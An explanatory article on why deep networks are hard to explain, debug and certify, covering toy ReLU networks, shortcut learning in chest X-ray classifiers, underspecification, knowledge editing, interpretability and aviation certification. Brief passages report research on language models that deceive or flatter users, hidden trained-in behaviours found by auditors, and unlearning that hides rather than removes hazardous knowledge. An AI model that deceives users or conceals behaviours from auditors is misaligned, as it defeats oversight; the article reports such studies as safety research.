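# Why deep learning is hard to certify and explain, and whether explainability costs performance

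## What makes a deep network a black box

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning behind most current systems for recognising images, transcribing speech and generating text. It produces deep networks, which are functions made of many layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps. Engineers choose a network's overall shape, but training determines the numbers inside it from data, so nobody writes its behaviour line by line. This makes it hard for engineers to repair a faulty network, for authorities to decide whether it is safe to use, and for anyone to find out why it produced a particular decision. Symbolic systems, which reason with explicit, human-readable facts and rules, can show their reasoning but are hard to extend to messy, large-scale problems. Much of the resulting dispute is about a supposed performance-explainability trade-off, the claim that making a model more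 explainable lowers its performance.

Critics usually call deep networks black boxes. In this sense, a black box is a model whose inputs and outputs people can see, but they cannot follow how it gets from one to the other, even with access to every number in it. That last condition needs explaining, because a network's arithmetic is simple and people can inspect every step.

### Layers, training and rules

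A layer takes a list of numbers and returns another list. Each unit of the layer (a "neuron") multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function (Bollig, 2026, *Verification of Neural Networks*). The most common activation function in theoretical work on verification is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero (ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)). A network feeds the output of one layer into the next. Without a nonlinear step such as ReLU, any stack of layers could compute no more than a single layer can.

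Training usually starts from random weights. A program runs the network on a small batch of examples with known answers, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this over many batches. For a network that screens loan applications, the examples might be past borrowers and whether they repaid. The procedure doesn't require any single weight to stand for something a person could name.

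A symbolic system for the same job might consist of three rules:

1. If the applicant missed a payment in the past twelve months, refuse.
2. If the monthly repayment would exceed 30 per cent of monthly income, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

Suppose an applicant with a clean record earns 3,000 a month and would repay 1,050 a month. The repayment is 35 per cent of income, so the system refuses the loan under rule 2. Because the applicant can see which rule led to the refusal, they can dispute it, for instance by showing that the income figure is wrong. A network trained on past borrowers might refuse the same person, but its record of the decision would be a long series of multiplications, with no stated rule to dispute.

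### Two networks that compute a maximum

Bollig gives a pair of very small networks that make the difficulty visible. Both take two numbers, x1 and x2, pass them through three ReLU units, and combine the results into one output. The tidy network has these weights:

- u1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- u2 = ReLU(x2)
- u3 = ReLU(−x2)
- output = u1 + u2 − u3

A patient reader can work out that this always outputs the larger of the two inputs, max(x1, x2). The last two units together give x2, whatever its sign, and u1 adds the amount, if any, by which x1 exceeds x2.

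The untidy network has the same shape and different numbers:

- u1 = ReLU(0.33·x1 + 0.2·x2)
- u2 = ReLU(−0.1·x1 + 1.13·x2)
- u3 = ReLU(1.03·x1 − 1.03·x2)
- output = 0.24·u1 + 0.84·u2 + 0.97·u3 + 0.07

Bollig says it is less clear what this network computes, and lists its outputs for the first three inputs below. The last two rows show the outputs with the same weights for less convenient inputs.

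| Input (x1, x2) | u1 | u2 | u3 | Output | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 1.39 | 1.96 | 1.03 | 3.049 | 3 |
| (4, 9) | 3.12 | 9.77 | 0 | 9.026 | 9 |
| (4, 93) | 19.92 | 104.69 | 0 | 92.79 | 93 |
| (100, 0) | 33 | 0 | 103 | 107.90 | 100 |
| (−5, −3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | −3 |

On Bollig's three inputs, the untidy network also computes approximately the maximum, though it takes some algebra to see this from the weights. When both inputs are positive and x2 is larger, u3 is zero and the other two units are active, so the network reduces to 0.9972·x2 − 0.0048·x1 + 0.07, which is almost x2. When x1 is moderately larger, it reduces to 0.9943·x1 − 0.0019·x2 + 0.07, which is almost x1. But once x1 is more than about eleven times x2, u2 drops to zero and the output is up to 8 per cent too high. If both inputs are negative, the approximation fails altogether. Testing only Bollig's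 three inputs would reveal neither fault.

The algebra worked because three units, each either active or at zero, allow at most eight combinations, and each combination gives one short formula. A hundred units allow up to 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30, and large language models have billions of weights. Networks with very different weights can also compute the same function. For example, ten units in a layer can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders without changing what the network computes. Doubling the weights and bias that feed a ReLU unit while halving its outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged.

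### Three sources of opacity

People call systems opaque for different reasons, which call for different remedies. In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity in algorithms, a scheme that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) extends to AI governance. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or state. Even the three loan rules would be opaque to applicants if the bank refused to publish them, and the remedy would be to order their disclosure. The second is a lack of expertise among people who cannot read code, which education or a hired specialist can reduce. The third is a mismatch between learned computation and human reasoning. A network adds up many small contributions that happen to fit the data, whereas people reason with a few factors they can name.

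The mismatch remains even when the weights are public. All the numbers in the untidy network are printed, and readers can check the table with basic arithmetic, but they still can't easily tell from the numbers what the network is for.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) objects to treating human limits as mere "illiteracy", since an expert who understands how a model works in principle may still be unable to examine it because of its size. It also argues that learned systems are often opaque in principle, because training sets part of their programming without human oversight and people may not know which parts came from the data. The point about size seems right. The second argument is weaker, because not knowing how a program came about does not stop anyone from working out what it does. The algebra above, for example, requires no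 knowledge of where the untidy network's weights came from. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes "prediction opacity", which concerns the function that training produces, from "learning opacity", which concerns the training process itself.

### What "transparent" can mean

People often claim that one kind of model is transparent and another isn't, without defining "transparent". Lipton (2016) criticized this in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* and distinguished three senses of the word.

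A model is *simulatable* if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. Lipton points out that a long enough list of rules, or a deep enough decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions), can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The untidy network easily meets this standard, since a person with a calculator can fill in any row of the table within a minute or two. This is a reason to doubt that simulatability alone amounts to understanding.

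*Decomposability* requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. Of the two networks, only the tidy one has it. Lipton cautions that even in a decomposable model, a weight that looks meaningful can be fragile. In a simple linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weakened immunity.

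*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Deep learning has no such guarantee. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps Lipton's three headings but uses the term to mean openness of the mathematical process from input to output. A deep network with published weights would meet this definition but not Lipton's.

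In late 2026, researchers began to question how badly large networks fail on decomposability. They had long held that single neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things and so make little sense individually. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes as a working hypothesis that this view rested on misread evidence and that most neurons can now be understood. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise say that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

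If these findings hold up, the parts of a large network are far more readable than its reputation suggests, but that does not make the whole network readable. In a short pseudonymous post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token (a word or piece of a word) to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore be more decomposable but even harder for a person to simulate.

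### Four questions that come apart

The word "explainable" tends to cover several questions, including whether a person can read a model, whether someone can explain a single output, whether anyone can prove that the model has a given property, and whether it works well. The technical terms do little to separate these questions. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) uses "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting that structure to scientific knowledge. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) uses "explainability" for making a decision comprehensible without going into the exact procedure. The terms *interpretable model* and *post-hoc explanation* are clearer.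 An interpretable model is one whose own structure people can read and follow. A post-hoc explanation is an account of an output that a separate method, or the model itself, produces after training.

A pattern can be easy to understand and still be dangerous to act on. Lipton describes a model for predicting death from pneumonia that gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. This was true of the hospital records because doctors had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept those patients alive.

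Gambhir and colleagues cite AlphaFold, a network that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, as extremely difficult to interpret, though its predictions are still based on biochemical principles. Scientists can make good use of these predictions even though they can't follow the computation.

Explaining one output does not require a readable model either. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose the moves in a game and another, trained on human players' explanations, put the strategy into words. The second model's explanations of those moves could be plausible but lack *faithfulness*, the accuracy with which an explanation describes what a model computed. People, too, may explain their decisions through a different process from the one that produced the decisions.

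We can prove properties of a network without understanding what its weights mean. The formula for the untidy network shows that whenever x1 lies between 0 and x2, and x2 is at most 100, the output is within 0.69 of the true maximum. This guarantee covers infinitely many inputs, even though nobody can interpret the network's individual weights. Bollig proves more generally that, for any ReLU network, an algorithm can in principle settle every property expressible in linear arithmetic and logic, though doing so for networks of practical size is a separate problem. A proved property also doesn't make a system useful, since a loan network that refused every applicant would provably treat men and women alike.

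### Who needs to know what

Which of these questions matters depends on who is asking. A developer needs to know what to change in the model or its data when something goes wrong. A certifier, who must formally establish that a system meets its safety requirements, needs evidence about the whole range of conditions in which the system will work, so an explanation of one output helps little. A judge needs reasons that the parties can challenge. Lipton, discussing European proposals for a right to explanation, infers that a useful explanation must rest on falsifiable claims and offer a way to change the decision if those claims are false. A patient has to weigh a recommendation against the alternatives, so the system's error rate for similar patients may matter more than its inner workings. The customer refused a loan will often want to know what would have changed the decision. In the example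 above, an income of 3,500 would have been enough. Garouani and colleagues observe that counterfactual explanations of this sort give end users something to act on but don't show developers how to correct the model.

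## Why a trained network resists debugging

Debugging usually takes four steps: reproducing a fault, locating its cause, repairing it, and checking that the repair broke nothing else. Suppose the bank's programmer had typed 3 per cent instead of 30 in the second loan rule. The system would refuse nearly every applicant. The programmer could trace each refusal to that rule and correct one number, and the rule about missed payments would work as before. With a trained network, engineers can often reproduce a fault, but the other three steps are much harder.

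### A fault in an X-ray classifier

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai. They used X-rays from a third system, in Indiana, only for testing. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The network trained on both systems scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those systems, but only 0.815 on those from Indiana.

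Anyone with the network and some X-rays from other hospitals could reproduce this drop, but developers who tested only on data from the original hospitals would not have seen it.

Faults in language models can be harder to reproduce because these models often choose their words partly at random. Removing the randomness doesn't always solve the problem. *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed*, from the anonymous website Neuron Persona Library, describes an experiment that artificially raised or lowered the activity of single neurons in a language model. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when the experimenters changed only the batch, the group of prompts that the computer processes together. The rate may be much lower in ordinary use, which involves no such pushes.

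Zech and colleagues first looked for the cause of the X-ray fault in the data. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2 per cent of the NIH ones. Ranking patients by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, scored 0.861. A network could therefore do well by recognising the hospital. A second network, trained to do just that, correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9 per cent of the X-rays from these two systems.

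Heat maps of this second network highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have solved the problem, because other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty from any one of 36 regions, on average.

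Researchers call this kind of fault shortcut learning. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) defines it as the use of patterns that predict the answer in the training data but have no causal connection to the task. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) stresses that showing a shortcut is available does not show that a model uses it. The heat maps in which the token appeared came from the hospital-naming network, so they are only indirect evidence about the pneumonia network.

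Zech and colleagues obtained better evidence by changing the training data. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each system, with the same overall rate of pneumonia. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two systems.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two systems | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
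| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The gap between inside and outside scores nearly disappeared when the hospital no longer predicted the disease. The figures in the last column are imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the network was using the shortcut.

This experiment located the cause in the data but did not show which of the network's 6,963,081 parameters carried the shortcut. Eight years later, *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) still described shortcut learning in medical AI as an established phenomenon whose mechanism had not been established. Its authors knew of no earlier work that had identified the internal parts responsible for a shortcut in a medical vision transformer, a common type of image network.

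Outside testing does not expose every shortcut either. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a network for detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, that scored 0.940 on images with a chest drain and 0.770 on images without one. Doctors insert drains to treat the condition, so the network did best on patients who already had a diagnosis. As Zech and colleagues point out, a shortcut based on common medical practice may work at every hospital and still have little clinical use.

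### Many weights, and no isolated changes

The pneumonia case could be blamed on one badly assembled dataset, but the argument that networks in general are hard to debug has three broader premises: a network's behaviour depends on many weights at once, a change to any part of the network can affect any part of its behaviour, and networks with equal test scores can behave differently in use.

Recent measurements support the first premise. The largest Gemma 3 model in inneratom-ai's comparison needed about 286,000 active neurons per token. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get even one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. An engineer looking for the equivalent of the mistyped loan rule may therefore find no single faulty part.

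The best-known statement of the second premise is "Changing Anything Changes Everything", from Sculley and colleagues' 2015 paper *Hidden technical debt in machine learning systems*. They called the problem entanglement. For example, if the values of one input shift, the importance of all the other inputs may change too. This also happens in much simpler models, such as Lipton's linear model of flu risk.

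The untidy maximum network is a small example of entanglement. For the input (100, 0), it gives 107.90 instead of 100. Lowering the output weight of its third unit from 0.97 to about 0.893 corrects this answer. But that unit is active whenever x1 exceeds x2, so the change also affects inputs where the network was already accurate. For (100, 50), the output falls from 99.4 to 95.5.

Bollig's three test inputs would not reveal the damage. Two of them leave the third unit at zero, and the output for (3, 2) changes from 3.049 to 2.970, which is slightly closer to the right answer. A person can trace the side effect by hand in a network with three units, but with millions of weights, engineers have to rely mostly on tests, which may miss similar side effects.

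### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) provide the main evidence for the third premise in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. To look for such differences, they trained the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training.

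Fifty copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The standard deviation was about 0.1 percentage points, so the copies looked interchangeable. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the original photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

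D'Amour and colleagues also compared the copies' answers image by image. Two copies disagreed on 16 per cent of the ordinary test images and on 51 per cent of the images in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied settings. Part of that increase was inevitable, because the copies were right about only 26 per cent of the ObjectNet images, and two copies that are both wrong can give different answers.

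In a more practical, medical example, the researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, varying only the random starting weights in the last stage of training. The networks' scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the networks were almost equally well calibrated on each of the four familiar camera types, but their calibration clearly differed on the new one. The standard test would have given a hospital no basis for choosing between them.

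The pneumonia fault was different because the shortcut raised the ordinary test score. Training therefore favoured it, and retraining with a new seed would probably have produced it again. The remedy was to change the data. When a procedure is underspecified, by contrast, some of the models it can return may already behave well, but developers need extra tests to find them. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that requiring good behaviour in such cases need not lower the ordinary score.

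These experiments are six years old, and the largest language model in them had 340 million parameters. Developers of today's largest models can hardly afford fifty full training runs to measure how much the results differ between runs.

### How engineers repair networks

The most direct repair is to collect better data and train again. Balancing the pneumonia cases removed the gap between hospitals but lowered the score on the original two systems from as much as 0.899 to 0.739. A developer who judged the repair by that score would have rejected it. The balanced network also scored lower in Indiana (0.732) than the original faulty network (0.815), which had learned from much more data. The Indiana figures are too imprecise for a firm comparison, but discarding data to remove a shortcut may do more harm than leaving the shortcut in place.

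Engineers can also keep all the data and train the network so that its answer doesn't depend on which hospital or scanner an image came from. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* warns that this can remove a real shortcut, suppress medically relevant differences between groups of patients, or both.

Fine-tuning continues training from the existing weights, using examples of the desired behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for fine-tuning methods to reduce ten known faults in language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, measured the results and tried again. The best methods significantly reduced all ten faults,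 and also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

This result weakens the case that networks resist repair, since the agents needed a reliable way to measure a fault but did not need to locate its cause inside the model. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) lists three existing benchmarks for privacy violations, for instance. The method helps less with faults that nobody has learned to measure, such as the hospital shortcut before external testing.

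Engineers can also edit weights directly, usually to change a fact stored in a language model. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT treat certain layers as a lookup table, in which the internal representation of a subject (say, a city) retrieves facts about it. They calculate a small change to the weights of those layers so that the subject retrieves the new fact. This takes far less computation than retraining.

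Repair with provable guarantees replaces trial and error with a mathematical problem. The engineer states a condition that the repaired network must meet, and a program called a solver looks for weights that meet it. Often nobody has written down such a condition. *Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool that infers conditions from patterns of firing neurons, and a repair method, NNrepair, that passes these conditions to a solver. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies guaranteed repair to fairness.

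This kind of guarantee holds only under its stated condition. If an engineer repaired the untidy maximum network and proved it accurate for all positive inputs up to 100, it could still give wrong answers for negative inputs.

### What else changes

Direct editing gives the clearest measurements of side effects because researchers know exactly which fact they meant to change. These side effects can be severe. *ManiEdit* (2026) applied a series of edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, and tested it on three simple language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. With two existing methods, accuracy fell to nearly zero after 100 edits. With a third, it took up to 500 edits to fall that far.

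Editing many facts at once can also be harmful. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) found that thousands of simultaneous edits with MEMIT or a later method, AlphaEdit, made a model substantially worse at mathematics, sentiment analysis and inference. *KLOD* (2026) suggests that each edit may slightly shift the probabilities of words unrelated to the edited fact, and that these shifts could accumulate into such damage.

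Newer editing methods preserve a model's abilities much better in their developers' own tests. ManiEdit kept its model's abilities close to the original after 500 edits, and Latent Knowledge Scalpel did so after 10,000. With *FisherEdit* (2026), perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 10.83 after 200 edits to 11.11 after 1,000. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) edited two models that generate text by filling in gaps. Their average scores on six tasks unrelated to the edits stayed within 0.5 and 1.8 points of the originals.

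*MedKIT* (2026), a benchmark for adding medical knowledge to language models, is useful here because it promotes no editing method, whereas developers choose the tests for their own methods. It found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit disturbed related facts and reduced general abilities. Methods that store the new knowledge in an added component left neighbouring facts largely unchanged. Continued training caused milder but systematic changes. These results count against the strong reading of "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A change can alter anything, but the amount varies greatly with the method, and engineers can keep it small on the abilities they measure.

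Side effects on abilities that nobody measures are harder to rule out. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) examined a model after ROME was used to edit facts such as Tirana being the capital of Albania. A conventional yes-or-no test of the model's character showed almost no change, so an engineer who ran only that test would have missed the side effects that appeared in longer answers. In those answers, the edited model often drifted to the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and recast entertainers as political figures. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception.

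### Tracing a fault inside the network

Locating the cause of a fault is the missing step in debugging a network. Mechanistic interpretability tries to supply it by working out what computations the network performs. Researchers first choose a behaviour and some inputs that produce it. They divide the network's internal activity into features, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable thing, and trace which features pushed the output towards the behaviour. Then they switch those features off and run the network again. If the behaviour disappears and other behaviours remain, the features probably helped to cause it.

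The features may be single neurons, or combinations of neurons that a second network has learned to pick out. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) uses such combinations to study GPT-2, an early language model. It replaces the model's attention and feed-forward parts with "transcoders", networks trained to imitate each part using a small set of features. In the transcoders for one stage of attention, only about 10 to 20 features are active on each token. This leaves far fewer features to check, but they describe the original model only as well as the transcoders imitate it.

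If single neurons are readable, researchers can study the network directly instead of an imitation of it. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates, from preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, that about 90 per cent of these halves have one main job. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata acknowledges that the new percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weight weak activations are given.

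Tigges and colleagues tested a related claim in a different Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations they studied raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. inneratom-ai objects that the test left an always-active part of the model untouched. With that part included, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons, not 8.

Shone and Dunlap addressed the objection that a model's knowledge of a fact is spread over many neurons. They found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so the knowledge can still be interpreted. This weakens the first premise, because even though behaviour depends on many weights, an engineer may be able to identify the group of neurons responsible and say what each contributes.

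It weakens the second less. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both when the model recalls the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it recalls who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron has a clear function, but changing it to correct one of these answers could affect the other.

Some evidence counts against reading networks neuron by neuron. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, patterns across many neurons gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons did. AlexNet lacks later design improvements that, according to Cammarata, made neurons more readable, so both findings may be right for the networks studied.

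*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns more generally that interpretability methods, including some that intervene on the network, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. The paper argues that researchers should test each explanation against explicit alternatives and state how uncertain it is. For the X-ray classifier, someone who found neurons that respond to the metal token would still have to switch them off, check whether the diagnoses changed, and compare the effect with that of switching off other neurons.

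Comparing two versions of a model makes the search easier. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) matched each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and found that this helped an auditor discover behaviours that someone had trained into the model and hidden. They also examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge of cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and a low score on a test of that knowledge would not reveal the difference.

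Such comparisons could eventually help with underspecification too, by exposing differences between models that score equally well. But they are easier with a fine-tuned model, which inherits its neurons from the original, than with networks trained from different random starting weights, whose neurons don't match one to one. Before comparing D'Amour and colleagues' fifty image classifiers this way, researchers would have to work out which neurons, if any, serve the same function in each.

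## What certification asks for and where networks fall short

A certifier has to judge whether a network still has dangerous faults that nobody has found, while a developer debugging it works on known faults. Civil aviation has some of the strictest certification rules, and American and European authorities accept the standard DO-178C as the way to show that airborne software complies. The international committee that wrote DO-178C assumed that people turn written requirements into code. Nobody writes a network's behaviour that way, so several of the standard's checks are much less effective for networks.

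### How DO-178C works

Safety engineers work out what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed. The worst outcome sets the software's level, from A to E, and the level determines how much evidence developers need. The same program can have different levels depending on where it is used. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes a small network-based system that recognises which LED is connected to an aircraft computer from the way the LED's voltage changes with the current. The system has level D in cabin lighting but level A in emergency lighting, which passengers would need in an evacuation.

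| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Requirements to verify | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | High-level and low-level | Every condition in every decision |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | High-level and low-level | Every decision |
| C | Major, such as much more work for the crew | High-level and low-level | Every statement |
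| D | Minor | High-level | None |
| E | None | None | None |

Developers write the requirements in layers. System requirements state what the function must do for the aircraft, high-level requirements state what the software must do, and low-level requirements are detailed enough to write code from. Zietsman's *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that at level A, developers must trace every system requirement through these layers to the code and its tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Code without a corresponding requirement counts against the applicant even if it works correctly.

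Testers then derive tests from the requirements, using both normal and abnormal inputs, and measure how much of the code those tests ran. This measure is structural coverage. Suppose the cockpit must sound a warning when the landing gear is up (A) and the aircraft is below 500 feet (B), and the programmer writes a decision of the form "if A and B". At level C, one test with both conditions true would run every statement. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes three tests:

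| Test | Gear up (A) | Below 500 feet (B) | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Warning |
| 2 | Yes | No | Silence |
| 3 | No | Yes | Silence |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in altitude, and tests 1 and 3 only in the gear. If the programmer had written "or" instead of "and", tests 2 and 3 would both set off a false warning. If the programmer had forgotten to check the gear, test 3 would set one off. A decision with ten conditions needs at least eleven such tests, far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations.

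Coverage also helps find functions that nobody asked for. Suppose the programmer added a switch to silence the warning during maintenance and left it in the finished program. No requirement mentions the switch, so no requirements-based test would turn it on, and the coverage report would show that its code never ran. The developers would have to remove the code or justify it with a requirement and a test.

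### Full coverage from one input

The code that runs a ReLU network is short. The same few lines run for every unit, whatever the weights are, and they include one decision that sets negative sums to zero.

In the untidy maximum network, the input (4, 9) gives two units positive sums and the third a negative one. This single input therefore runs every line and takes both branches of the decision about negative sums. That decision has only one condition, so even MC/DC is complete. The output is close to the right answer, and the test doesn't reveal the network's errors on other inputs.

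In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer also point out that one test case can give 100 per cent coverage of a network. Counting units instead of lines hardly helps. The input (3, 2) activates all three units of the untidy network and again reveals no fault. Luettig and colleagues cite studies which found that covering neurons does not cover behaviour in the way that covering lines of code does.

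Tracing has a similar problem, because a reviewer who asked which requirement explains the weight 0.84 would learn only that it helps compute the maximum, as all the other weights do. A network can also have an unintended function without any extra code. The pneumonia network that exploited differences between hospitals ran the same lines of code as a network without that shortcut, so no coverage report could have exposed the shortcut.

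Zietsman blames the breakdown on AI systems being non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. This is true of language models that choose words partly at random, but it doesn't explain the problem for most of the networks that aircraft makers want to certify. As Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, a trained model responds consistently to similar inputs. Such a model can still be consistently wrong in a situation that no requirement covers.

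### The specification gap

The lack of detailed requirements leads to a simple argument against certifying networks:

1. To certify software, an authority needs a specification, a precise statement of what the software must do.
2. Nobody can write one for a task such as deciding whether something looks like a pedestrian.
3. If anybody could, programmers could turn it into ordinary code, and there would be little need for a network.

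If all of this is true, authorities can certify networks only where there is no point in using them. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) lends this conclusion some support by describing supervised learning, or training on examples with known answers, as a way to approximate functions that people cannot easily implement.

But a network can be useful even when a specification exists. ACAS X, a system that advises pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision, looks up its advice in tables that engineers calculated in advance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tables are hard to fit on current certified hardware, and that a network can replace them using much less memory. The tables are the specification, so developers can compare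 the network's answer with every entry. The compression loses some accuracy, so some designs pair the network with a conventional part that keeps the answers correct.

Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, likewise used a compact network to replace a slow algorithm that recommends cruising altitudes. Its engineers could check the network's outputs against those of the old algorithm. In both cases, the network is useful because it is smaller or faster than the existing solution.

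Engineers can't list the features that make a shape look like a pedestrian, but they can require a system to detect 98 per cent of pedestrians within a certain distance, in certain light and weather. Aviation already uses such performance requirements. Luettig and colleagues cite GPS, whose error on some routes must stay within 0.124 nautical miles 95 per cent of the time. For landings in poor visibility, the target probability of touching down too close to the start of the runway is about one in a million. Applicants can support this with as few as 46 successful test approaches. That is far too few on its own, but engineers also have physical models of how the aircraft and the radio signals behave. They have no comparable models for the errors of an image network.

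A percentage can also hide the most important failures. A detector that finds 98 per cent of pedestrians might miss nearly everyone in a wheelchair and still meet the requirement, unless whoever wrote the requirement had thought of wheelchair users.

The LED system shows that even a simple physical task can raise this problem. Its developers had laboratory measurements of how each LED behaves, but they could not establish that they had listed every factor affecting those measurements, and they had no accepted way to decide how much test data was enough. Measurements alone also could not account for every other device that someone might plug in.

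The specification gap is therefore narrower than the argument implies. It mostly doesn't apply to networks that imitate a known table or algorithm. For perception, developers can specify performance, but they still have to show that their data cover the conditions in which the system will operate.

### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing learning assurance, a replacement for the traditional checks that is centered on this problem. Applicants have to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the network will perform well enough on inputs it has not seen.

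Engineers usually draw ordinary development as a V, with requirements running down one side and verification up the other. A second V for data and training turns this into a W. Cima and colleagues, who work for EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, take as their example a camera system that looks out for other aircraft. For such a system, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers set requirements in the usual way, such as how far away the system must detect another aircraft.
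2. They collect and label images that fit the requirements, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. Before training, they choose performance measures, candidate designs, and the software and hardware for training.
4. They train networks and use the validation images to select one.
5. They evaluate that network on the test images, which played no part in training or selection, and report its failures to the safety engineers.
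6. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. They check the converted network's speed, memory use and accuracy, because conversion can change its behaviour.
8. In an independent check, reviewers confirm that the data met the requirements and that the developers used them correctly. Engineers then verify the whole system.

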